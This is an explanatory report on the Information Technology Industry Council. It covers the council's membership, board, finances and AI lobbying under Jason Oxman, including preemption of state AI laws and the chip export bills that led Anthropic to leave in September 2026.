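# The Information Technology Industry Council: its members and how AI companies shape its AI policy under Jason Oxman

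## What ITI is, who belongs to it and who pays for it

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association that lobbies the US government and others on behalf of technology companies. Its members design AI chips, rent out computing power, train AI models and sell the devices and software that run them. Jason Oxman has led it since 2019. Members can end up paying for lobbying against bills they support. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, left in September 2026 because ITI opposed three bills on chip exports that Anthropic supported.

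### What a trade association does

A trade association represents companies in one industry before governments. Its members fund it through yearly dues, and its staff follow bills, comment on draft regulations, meet officials and testify in Congress. For tax purposes, ITI is a "business league", the American category for non-profit groups that work to improve business conditions in a trade.

Rival companies share an association because they want many of the same things from government. Intel and the Taiwanese company TSMC compete to manufacture other companies' chips, but both build factories in the United States, and both would gain if Congress extended a tax credit for such factories that expires at the end of 2026. Mike Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, asked the Senate banking committee for that extension on ITI's behalf (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). Sharing a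 staff costs each company less than running its own campaign, and a request from a whole industry looks less like one company seeking a favour.

The arrangement is harder to run when members' interests diverge. The association can stay silent, look for wording all members can accept, or take a position that some members reject. Its consensus position is the one it adopts as its members' collective view, though individual members may disagree with it.

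Three US policy terms matter for ITI's work on AI. Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad, in this case AI chips and the machines that make them. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In June 2025, for instance, large technology companies pushed a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. A milder version, floor preemption, sets a federal minimum and leaves stronger state laws in force. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly US defence policy bill. Congress reliably passes it, so legislators often attach other measures to it.

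### Origins, work and leadership

ITI was founded in 1916, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Its office is in Washington on K Street, a street long associated with lobbying. On its website in 2008, ITI called itself "widely recognized as the tech industry's most effective lobbying organization". *Information Technology Industry Council*, its entry with NASCIO, the association of state governments' chief information officers, describes it as "the global voice of the tech sector".

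ITI lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for July to September, a quarterly filing required by federal law, lists nine of its own staff as lobbyists and work in fourteen issue areas, including high-skilled immigration, corporate tax, radio spectrum and commercial space. AI came up in several areas, with AI bills listed under science, data centres under energy, and export controls and the Chip Security Act under trade. The Chip Security Act was one of the three bills over which Anthropic left ITI a year later.

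Some of ITI's work has little to do with Congress. In November 2013 it formed a division for companies that sell technology to federal, state and local government, with fourteen initial participants, according to StateScoop's *ITI creates new public sector division*. It has also long housed INCITS, a committee that writes technical standards for information technology. A separate body, USITO, represents ITI in China, along with the Semiconductor Industry Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to USITO (2026).

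Oxman is a lawyer who has spent most of his career in trade associations. He clerked at the Maine Supreme Court, worked on broadband policy at the Federal Communications Commission and joined the Consumer Technology Association in 2006, according to CEO Update's *Jason Oxman, Information Technology Industry Council*. From 2012 he ran the Electronic Transactions Association, a payments industry group with about 500 member companies. ITI's board elected him president and chief executive in January 2019, as American Banker's *Jason Oxman leaving ETA for tech council CEO role* reported, and he took over at the end of February. He also chairs a coalition on AI at the American Society of Association Executives, according to a speaker biography published in 2025 by Nasscom, India's technology association. The coalition deals with associations' own use of AI rather than AI legislation.

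### The members

Flynn put ITI's membership at 80 companies in June 2026. *ITI chooses another tech association leader as CEO* (Bryant, 2019) put it at about 70 when the board chose Oxman.

Flynn described the members by their place in the AI stack, ITI's name for the layers that AI depends on: infrastructure (chips, data centres, energy), data, models, applications, and a layer of governance and security that spans the others. A company can work in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud service, trains frontier models and sells applications, so a rule aimed at any layer is likely to affect it.

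Axios' *Scoop*, the September 2026 report of Anthropic's exit, names Nvidia, whose processors train most large AI models, as a member. Flynn named the chip companies Intel and TSMC as members. TSMC is Taiwanese, so ITI's membership is not exclusively American, although ITI presents its members to Congress as the builders of "the American AI stack".

Flynn named Microsoft and Google, which both rent out computing power. Telecom Live's *AI safeguards*, a short repost of a news story from March 2026, lists as members Amazon, which also rents out computing power, and Apple, which mainly makes devices. Accenture, a consulting firm that installs other companies' technology for its clients, is further from the centre of AI development. Its published accounts show that it pays ITI dues.

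The frontier developers among ITI's members, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models, are Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was also a member until September 2026. It is not clear when OpenAI and Anthropic joined. OpenAI was a member by March 2026, when Telecom Live listed it. Anthropic was a member by June, when Flynn told the Senate that "ITI member companies" had launched programmes to help defenders find software flaws, and a footnote gave Anthropic's Project Glasswing as one of two examples. Neither can be among the older members. In 2019 Bryant's examples of ITI's big names were Apple, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

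Meta's membership is unconfirmed. Flynn, Axios, Telecom Live and Technology Magazine each name a few members, but not Meta. USITO counts Meta as a member, but a company can belong to USITO without belonging to ITI. Meta, then called Facebook, was probably a member in 2018. ITI's tax return for that year lists a Joel Kaplan as vice chair of the board, and Facebook's head of global policy at the time had that name.

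### The board

An unpaid board of directors governs ITI. Its tax return doesn't list the directors' employers, so linking a director to a company requires a second source.

The clearest case is Brian Huseman, whose job was to represent Amazon in Washington. Bryant identifies him as Amazon's vice president of public policy and as chair of the committee that led the 2018 and 2019 search for a new chief executive, which ended in Oxman's selection. ITI's returns list Huseman as vice chair of the board, to which Oxman answered, in 2019 and as its chair in 2020.

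Allen Thompson succeeded Barbara Baffer as chair of ITI's board in September 2024, with Michael Kennedy as vice chair. The think tank ITIF has a biography of an Allen Thompson who joined Intel from the aerospace company RTX, where he led a government relations team. This is very likely the same person, but the evidence is only the shared name and line of work. Vice chairs often become chair, as Huseman, Baffer and Maria Cino did. This information is from the end of 2024, and the board's officers may have changed since.

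If Huseman and Thompson are typical, ITI's directors are mostly its members' own lobbyists. The board would then be well informed about policy, but the people who supervise ITI's positions would also be arguing for their employers' positions.

### The money

The latest return in ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd*, a page in the news organisation's database of non-profit tax filings, covers the year to November 2024. ITI took in $22.2 million that year and spent $21.0 million. A profile in the AssociationExecs directory, *Information Technology Industry Council*, breaks down the income from the same return:

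| Income, year to November 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Membership dues | $17,318,120 | 77.9% |
| Service fees | $1,281,744 | 5.8% |
| Investment income | $1,149,689 | 5.2% |
| Programme fees | $662,400 | 3.0% |
| Member-directed programmes | $649,694 | 2.9% |
| Registration fees | $515,000 | 2.3% |
| Gains on sales of assets | $423,285 | 1.9% |
| Other programme income (the remainder) | $221,864 | 1.0% |

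Dues supply nearly four-fifths of the budget, and some of the smaller amounts, such as income from the programmes that members direct, probably also come from members. ITI reported no government grants and no donations.

Dividing the dues by 80 members gives an average of about $216,000 a year. This is a rough figure because the dues are from 2024 and the member count is from 2026; with 70 members, the average would be about $247,000. A more serious problem is that members may pay very different amounts. Many trade associations charge by company size, and the return gives only the total. The average would still be about $216,000 if ITI's 20 largest members paid $500,000 each, together more than half of the dues, and the other 60 paid about $122,000 each.

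Accenture, an ITI member, publishes its dues. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* (the number is the section of the tax code for business leagues) lists its ITI dues as $250,000. That was less than the $350,000 it paid the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and more than the $204,500 it paid the National Association of Manufacturers. Accenture is a very large company, but its ITI dues are only slightly above the average. This could mean that ITI's dues rise only a little with company size, or that ITI bases them on something other than total size, such as revenue from technology products, but one member's payment isn't enough to tell which.

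A single company has limited financial leverage over ITI if it threatens to leave. ITI would lose about 1% of its revenue if a member that paid the average amount left, and only a little over 2% if the member paid $500,000. Several large members acting together would have more leverage.

ITI's income has grown faster than its membership. Revenue rose by almost half from $15.0 million between the 2018 and 2024 returns, while the number of member companies rose from about 70 to 80 over a slightly longer period. Inflation explains part of the gap. The rest must come from higher payments per member, new members that pay more than the old ones did, or income other than dues.

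Salaries are ITI's largest cost, at about 57% of spending. Oxman received $1,340,531, plus $122,225 in other compensation such as benefits, according to the latest return. His predecessor, Dean Garfield, received $966,322 in his last full year.

### What ITI spends on lobbying

Accenture's disclosure can also be used to estimate ITI's lobbying costs. American companies cannot take a tax deduction for the part of their dues that pays for lobbying, so associations tell members how large that part is. For Accenture's ITI dues, it was $43,750, or 17.5%. If the same share applied to every member, ITI spent about $3.0 million of its dues on lobbying in a year. This estimate comes from one company's accounts rather than from ITI, and the quarterly federal filings may show a different figure because the tax code and the disclosure law define lobbying differently.

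The other four-fifths of the dues can also pay for policy work, because the tax definition of lobbying mostly covers attempts to influence legislation and contacts with very senior officials. It usually excludes comments on an agency's draft rule, policy papers and work on technical standards.

ITI hires outside lobbying firms in addition to its own staff. One of them, Tiber Creek Group, reported $50,000 from ITI for the first quarter of 2024, according to a filing on ProPublica. Another, Fierce Government Relations, has also registered to lobby for it. ITI makes little use of campaign money. Its political action committee, through which its people donate to candidates, had raised $74,363 in the 2024 election cycle by the end of June, according to ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Political Action Committee (Iti Pac)*.

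These are small sums beside what the biggest technology companies spend on their own lobbying. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than ITI's entire budget for 2024. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet (Google's parent) $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, Fortune (2026) reported. That is about seven times the average member's annual ITI dues, so by the time Anthropic left, its own lobbying operation was already far larger than what its dues are likely to have bought.

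## How members' interests become an ITI position on AI

In a footnote to a letter sent to the party leaders in Congress on 8 September 2025, ITI (2025) called itself "a consensus-driven organization" and said the letter gave "the collective opinions of our member companies" rather than the position of any one of them. ITI did not define consensus, which could mean that every member agrees, or only that no member objects strongly enough to stop the others.

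Later events rule out the stricter meaning, because they show that one member's disagreement did not block a position. ITI criticised the Chip Security Act in that letter and again in June 2026, and it held to that position until Anthropic, which supported the bill, left ITI.

### From a bill to a published position

An event outside ITI usually starts the process. Shortly before the September 2025 letter, senators had added a chip export measure to a package of NDAA amendments. Government consultations can also start it. In October 2025 ITI sent recommendations on AI regulation to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as Smith (2025) reported in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*. A few months later it commented on draft guidance about AI and cybersecurity from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. ITI wanted more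 on risk management and on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, according to Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks* (2026).

The next steps are private. In a typical trade association, policy staff from the member companies discuss the bill or consultation in a committee, the association's staff write a draft, and members comment on it before publication. ITI probably works much the same way, but neither the September letter nor Flynn's Senate testimony of June 2026 names a committee, a drafter or a member that commented. They also don't show whether members voted, or whether a large company's objection counts for more than a small one's.

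The process becomes public again when ITI publishes its position. Oxman signed the September letter, and ITI copied it to the senior Republican and Democrat on each of seven committees. ITI called one chip bill "overly broad" but asked only for changes to another, on renting chips through the cloud. That difference may reflect bargaining among members, or ITI's staff may have judged what Congress would accept.

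The speed of some ITI statements is a better clue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, and by the next day Insurance Journal (2026) had reported ITI's praise for it. Eighty companies can hardly have reviewed the bill and agreed on a response in that time. Either ITI's staff had seen the draft early or they were applying a position that members had already accepted. In the second case, members have most influence when ITI first settles its view on a subject, perhaps long before the bill appears.

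### The June 2026 testimony

Flynn's testimony to the Senate banking committee on 11 June 2026 runs to twelve pages. He spoke in favour of about fifteen bills by name and against one, the Chip Security Act. He did not attribute any request to particular members, but their businesses make it fairly clear who would gain from each:

| Request to Congress | Members with the most direct interest | Other likely beneficiaries |
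|---|---|---|
| Write CAISI into law and increase its funding | Frontier developers | Companies that build products on frontier models |
| Act against distillation by foreign rivals | Frontier developers that keep their models closed | Cloud providers that sell access to those models |
| Extend the tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026 | Intel and TSMC | Chip designers and cloud providers, through greater supply |
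| Expand the power grid and speed up permits | Data centre builders such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon | Nvidia, which sells chips for data centres, and frontier developers |
| Renew a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information | Security and software companies | Most other members |
| Increase the budget of the export control agency by $215 million | Chip companies that need export licences | Other exporters of controlled technology |

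The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that assesses frontier models. Flynn asked Congress to make it permanent, to build on an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump had just issued. Developers already work with CAISI voluntarily. A permanent, better-funded CAISI could test their models faster and would strengthen their argument that states need not regulate the same models.

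Distillation means copying a model by training another on its outputs. A rival can do this by sending the model many questions and training on the answers, which costs far less than developing an equally capable model independently. Flynn told senators that foreign adversaries were in effect stealing American labs' work this way. He endorsed no particular bill, however, and wanted Congress to consult industry so that any measure would be "scoped carefully". Developers also use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models, so a broad ban could hurt some of ITI's members. ITI seems to have compromised by calling for action, which suits frontier developers, while leaving the terms open.

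Flynn was much more precise about factories and electricity. He wanted Congress to extend the tax credit's deadline and widen the credit to cover essential semiconductor materials. He also named three bills on electricity, including one on liquid cooling for AI, and called for general permitting reform. Data centre builders need all of this, but so does any member whose sales depend on new data centres.

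ITI's members also supplied some of the testimony's evidence. Four of its twenty footnotes cite members' publications. Flynn cited a Microsoft report for the statement that billions of people use AI models. His passage on factory jobs cites TSMC's announcement that it would raise its American investment to $165 billion. Another footnote cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages on their programmes for cyber defenders.

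In his Senate testimony for ITI, Flynn warned that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, equal to more than a third of the US grid. His source was a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House science office on 27 October 2025. Smith reported ITI's own submission to the same office the next day. OpenAI's argument for more electricity thus became part of ITI's testimony.

Flynn also said that AI was "shifting and creating jobs, not replacing them", and his footnote cited an article based on data from LinkedIn, which is owned by Microsoft, an ITI member. The article is thin support for such a broad claim, and its data comes from a company that gains if Congress believes the claim.

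### What the matching can prove

Matching requests to beneficiaries shows whose interests a position serves, but not who caused ITI to adopt it. Most requests have several beneficiaries. Companies that buy chips, for example, also have reason to want the factory credit. ITI's staff also know their members' businesses, so they could have written much of the list without anyone asking.

ITI's September 2025 letter had already supported a $122 million budget increase for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, so Flynn's $215 million was a larger version of the same request. A position that ITI repeats from year to year is weak evidence of which members have influence now.

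The banking committee oversees export controls, which helps explain why so much of the testimony is about them. Flynn asked for nothing on preemption, although only a week earlier ITI had praised a bill that would preempt state AI laws. The testimony alone is therefore an incomplete guide to members' priorities, since state AI laws also concern them.

Better evidence would come from a dispute in which ITI had to choose between members who wanted opposite things, or from a change in ITI's position soon after a company joined or left. Text that ITI took from a member also helps, such as the electricity figure, whose path from OpenAI to the Senate is documented. But the figure proves only that ITI used OpenAI's research, which OpenAI may never have asked it to do.

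### State AI laws

ITI's public language on state AI laws became firmer during 2025. ITI sent a letter for a House hearing on 21 May, when the House was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and the Republican majority entered it in the record, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025). Its inclusion does not prove that ITI backed the moratorium, because the majority also entered one from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which urged the committee to withdraw the measure. TechNet, another technology association, wrote for the same hearing that it supported the moratorium.

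The House would have imposed a direct moratorium, while the Senate's version attached conditions to funding, according to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stronger AI regulation. States that chose to join a $500 million AI programme would have to pause some of their AI rules.

ITI supported this programme. Its statement, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, described the programme as money "for AI infrastructure", called for "a predictable national framework" and urged senators to prioritise "the AI provision". The quoted passage does not mention the moratorium, which the Consumer Technology Association, the National Retail Federation and the US Chamber of Commerce all endorsed explicitly. The committee cut some of ITI's words, but it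 was collecting support for the provision and had little reason to cut an endorsement of the most disputed part.

ITI appears to have backed the measure containing the moratorium without endorsing the moratorium by name. That wording would have suited both members that wanted to stop states from regulating AI and members that cared mainly about infrastructure or did not want to be seen opposing state safety laws. It is unknown whether ITI chose the wording for that reason.

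The moratorium did not become law. On 10 December 2025, Oxman openly urged President Trump and Congress to create "a clear, preemptive national framework" so that businesses would not face "fifty different regulatory regimes", according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025). He was joining a campaign that the White House backed in March 2026, when the administration sent Congress a framework that called for preemption, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) reported.

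Oxman's phrase did not specify which state laws Congress should override, for how long, or what federal rules would replace them. The Great American AI Act, drafted by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws for three years. ITI praised the draft and said Congress must set a national standard. According to Insurance Journal, the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would leave oversight mostly to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to protect people from AI.

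The industry's political position then weakened. By late November 2026, Congress was considering floor preemption, and technology companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### OpenAI's blueprint and ITI's frontier safety framework

A member can also publish its own plan, as OpenAI did on 2 June 2026, nine days before Flynn testified. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that same week, according to Khan's (2026) commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

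OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes what the company calls "reverse federalism". California, New York and Illinois had developed similar frontier safety measures. Congress would make their common requirements national, add to them, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. States could still pass laws on matters such as youth protection, electricity and the environment.

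The plan would require frontier developers to test their models for severe risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to publish how they manage those risks. Independent auditors would check large developers every year. Companies would also have to report serious safety incidents, secure their unreleased models against theft and protect whistleblowers, with enforceable penalties if they failed.

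Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would need its evaluation before releasing them publicly. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI was therefore accepting more scrutiny than the law then required, but developers would still decide whether to release their models, and OpenAI would gain a single national set of rules.

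ITI's positions before December 2026 overlapped with this plan but were mostly less demanding:

| Subject | ITI before December 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | A national framework that preempts them; support for a draft with three years of preemption | Preemption only for frontier safety, once a comprehensive federal framework is in place |
| CAISI | Permanent status and more funding | The same, plus mandatory evaluation before release, without power to block |
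| Audits | Companies keep records of their risk assessments | Independent auditors check large developers every year |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | Legal protection for companies that share cybersecurity information | Mandatory reports of critical safety incidents, and legal certainty for developers that share safety information |
| Export controls | More resources for BIS; limits on what Congress fixes in law | Stronger controls and closure of known loopholes |

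ITI's position on audits comes from its earlier AI Accountability Framework, a guide to good practice for developers and the businesses that use their systems. The framework used "auditability" to mean that an organisation keeps documentation of its risk assessments, according to the news site MeriTalk. An organisation could do this without an outside audit, though the records would make one possible.

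ITI probably asked for less than OpenAI did because most of its members do not train frontier models but could still be affected by rules for them. Flynn told senators that regulating models would change how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centres, and so affect the market for chips. He may also have left out OpenAI's more ambitious proposals because they were new or outside the banking committee's remit.

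The gap on audits probably narrowed in September 2026, when three ITI members, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, joined Anthropic, Meta and xAI in a voluntary pledge to the White House that centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If ITI had then supported independent audits, those members would have had to do little more than they had already promised.

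On 7 December 2026, ITI (2026) announced its own federal framework for frontier AI safety, timed for the incoming Congress. Oxman's call a year earlier had been about which level of government should regulate AI in general, whereas the new framework is specifically about frontier safety, the subject of OpenAI's blueprint. ITI presented the framework as the technology industry's proposal for "a unified regulatory approach", although Anthropic, one of the main frontier developers, had left ITI about three months before the announcement.

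### The case for and against lobbying by consensus

Consensus lobbying can help legislators as well as companies. Flynn's testimony covered chip factories, the power grid, cybersecurity law, trade agreements and mineral supplies, and few individual companies could advise Congress on all of them. Members also check one another, because a request that favoured one cloud provider over its rivals would be unlikely to survive a process that included those rivals.

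ITI's record partly supports the common criticism that 80 companies can agree only on vague positions. It was specific about the factory credit and the BIS budget, where its positions probably hurt no member. It was vague about distillation, and about state laws in June 2025, where details could have divided the members. Chip exports are an exception, because ITI clearly opposed bills that one of its members came to support.

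Consensus can also keep individual companies from being publicly tied to a position. The Senate committee could count ITI among the supporters of its AI provision in 2025, but no member had to endorse the moratorium in its own name. When ITI attributes a letter to its members collectively, each can say the letter is not its own position. Legislators and voters then can't tell which companies wanted the letter, went along with it or objected.

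Other critics object to the industry's influence in general. In September 2026 a coalition that included ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards, and that states should stay free to go further. This was campaigning rather than research, and it was not aimed specifically at ITI. But if companies should not write their own rules, agreement among 80 of them does little to answer the objection. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since its blueprint would leave the rules to democratic governments rather than "private companies acting alone".

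A member that disagrees with an ITI position can leave, try to change the position internally, or stay and state its own view publicly, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when it called for stronger export controls. Outsiders are unlikely to see internal attempts to change a position.

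## When members disagree: chip exports and Anthropic's departure

Anthropic left ITI over export controls, the AI issue on which members' commercial interests conflict most directly. Chip companies lose sales when the government closes a foreign market or makes buyers wait for a licence. In June 2026 Flynn told the Senate banking committee that the American chip industry made about three-quarters of its 2023 sales abroad, and that companies put much of that revenue back into research and factories at home.

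Anthropic buys computing power to train its models, and its Chinese competitors need the same chips. Anthropic argues that America's lead in AI depends on having more computing power than China, and that export controls preserve that advantage. Controls would also hold back Claude's Chinese competitors, so they suit Anthropic's business as well as its stated concern for national security.

Other members have mixed interests. Microsoft and Amazon compete with foreign buyers for scarce chips, but they also run data centres abroad, and strict export rules can delay shipments there.

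### The disputes of 2025

Nvidia and Anthropic first clashed in public over the AI Diffusion Rule, the outgoing Biden administration's plan to limit exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" in January 2025, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls*. Anthropic endorsed it and called for more enforcement funding. ITI's position was closer to Nvidia's, as Oxman had urged the administration not to rush the rule out.

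That spring, Anthropic wrote in a blog post that smugglers had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any one company's interest. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced.

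In its letter to congressional leaders that September, ITI criticised three measures, including the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips. ITI warned that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free", and that buyers in allied countries might prefer them even if American chips were faster. It asked Congress to support a study of location tracking instead. It also wanted a narrower version of the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent through the cloud.

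ITI's third target was the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones. Neuffer (2025), the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, had explained in his own letter to Congress three days earlier that a company would have to certify that no American buyer wanted the chips it planned to export. Otherwise, the government would presume that it should refuse the licence. Neuffer objected that a single American buyer could hold up an export indefinitely just by signalling interest. ITI mainly complained that the bill would overload the licensing system.

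Giving American buyers priority would have suited companies that buy very large numbers of chips. In November 2025, press reports said that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. If the reports were right, two of ITI's largest members backed a measure that ITI had criticised on behalf of all its members. Both stayed in ITI, and they had good reason to tolerate one unwelcome letter because they also rely on ITI for work on electricity, tax and government contracts.

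Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's NDAA. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, welcomed reports of the decision after meeting President Trump, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. Nvidia had lobbied against the bill with White House support, so the effect of ITI's letter is impossible to determine.

### ITI's support for Anthropic against the Pentagon

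In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he had ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the two sides had argued for weeks over a $200 million contract. Anthropic had refused two clauses on the use of its technology for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to 9to5Mac's *Industry group representing Apple voices concern to Pentagon over Anthropic ban*.

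ITI wrote to Hegseth on 4 March that it was "concerned" the department might use such a designation "in response to a procurement dispute" (Reuters, *Exclusive-Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, 2026). It argued that this would create uncertainty for companies and that the military could lose access to the best products (Freifeld, Reuters). On 16 March, ITI joined three other associations in a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the department (TechNet, 2026).

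The letter did not name Anthropic. ITI objected only to the designation and so avoided the question of whether an AI company should be able to refuse military uses of its models. Its members could easily have disagreed on that question. Many members sell to the government, and any of them could have a contract dispute with it. CCIA (2026), another technology association, stated the shared worry more plainly when it objected to treating procurement law "as a sanction mechanism".

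Some members also had money at stake. Reuters described Amazon and Nvidia as major backers of Anthropic, so a designation that drove away Anthropic's customers would have hurt their investments. OpenAI might have won business that Anthropic lost, but it would then have been selling to a department that could treat it the same way.

Anthropic may not have been a member at the time, since Reuters connected it to ITI only through its investors. If Anthropic joined later, ITI defended it only because of what other companies could lose.

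### The three chip bills

Anthropic was already lobbying for tighter chip controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met members of Congress on 10 February 2026, after Trump allowed limited sales of Nvidia chips to China. After meeting Amodei, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren said she would introduce a bill with Republican Jim Banks to ban some of those sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

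The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three chip bills between January and April. The vote counts below come from American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports the bills. The provisions come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which described them in early December, after months of negotiation, so they differ in places from what the committee approved.

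| Bill | Main provisions in December 2026 | House committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months; restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | 42–2, 21 January |
| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | 42–0, 26 March |
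| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; gives allies 150 days to align their own controls | 36–8, 22 April |

Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, the best Nvidia chip that the US government allows into China, with exports approved case by case. The AI OVERWATCH Act would therefore mostly turn an existing restriction into law. In his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Jim Banks, the bill's Senate sponsor, presented it as a way to reinforce Trump's own policy.

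In mid-July the senators managing the NDAA included all three bills in their package of amendments. A news report on Banks's website, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), noted that the senators had cut the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. It also noted significant opposition to all three bills from technology companies, though the lobbying differed by bill.

The White House's position was unclear. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in late August that the White House opposed the bills, while Axios reported that it had given technical assistance on them. Both can be true, because administrations often help draft bills they do not want.

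### The arguments over the bills

Supporters want Congress to act because an administration can undo its own rules. Their clearest example is Trump's decision to allow some Nvidia sales. Another is the diffusion rule, which one administration wrote and the next abandoned. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter 6.17.2026* (2026) credits earlier controls with limiting Chinese AI labs but warns that smuggling, cloud access, distillation and weak controls in allied countries could erase America's lead in chips.

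Flynn made the opposite case for ITI in his June testimony. He argued that Congress should not fix technical limits in law "for years", because chips change faster than legislation. He said Congress should instead give BIS, the export control agency, more staff and money. ITI and Anthropic agreed on funding, as Anthropic had asked for more enforcement funding in 2025.

A new Commerce Department rule in November gave each side some support. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion. The rule shows that BIS can respond to a new problem without Congress. But it also formally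 rescinds the diffusion rule, which shows how easily an agency can undo its own rules.

On the Chip Security Act, Flynn argued that a legal mandate to verify chips' locations would make foreign customers think the US government controlled American technology. He cited European fears of an American "kill switch" for cloud services as evidence. He accepted that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, and he no longer led with ITI's earlier warning about "tracking-free" Chinese chips. The bill's supporters answer that without tracking, the government can't tell when a legally exported chip ends up in China.

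The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

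ITI was closest to the bills' supporters on chipmaking machines. Flynn told senators that China was making AI chips with machines legally imported from American allies, and that ITI wanted allies to adopt matching controls. The MATCH Act has the same aim, but it gives allies a deadline and then applies American restrictions to their companies. ITI wanted Washington to reach agreement with the allies first. ITI's approach is less likely to cause a trade dispute, but allies would face no penalty for delay.

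ITI's concern that foreign rivals would take over lost American sales is reasonable for chips that competitors can match, but weaker for Blackwell chips. American companies already could not sell these to China before the bill, so the ban would mainly remove the chance that a future administration might allow such sales.

### The September letter and Anthropic's resignation

In a letter on 3 September 2026, ITI asked the House and Senate armed services committees, which handle the NDAA, to remove all three bills. The letter went much further than Flynn's testimony, which had named only the Chip Security Act as a bill that ITI opposed. ITI argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets, according to Axios. It also called the 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity".

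Axios reported that Congress would have those 18 months to review export licences. Faisal and the July report on Banks's website both describe the 18 months as the length of the sales ban, and Faisal says Congress would have 30 days for its review. Their version is more likely, because an 18-month review of every licence would itself amount to a ban.

ITI later said the letter showed "widespread support" across technology and "broader business sectors", which suggests other business groups also signed it, although Axios named none.

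Axios reported on 8 September that Anthropic, which supported all three bills, was leaving ITI over the group's efforts to block them. The Senate was due back from its summer recess six days later, with the NDAA awaiting a vote. The resignation showed senators that the industry was divided just as ITI was telling them it was united.

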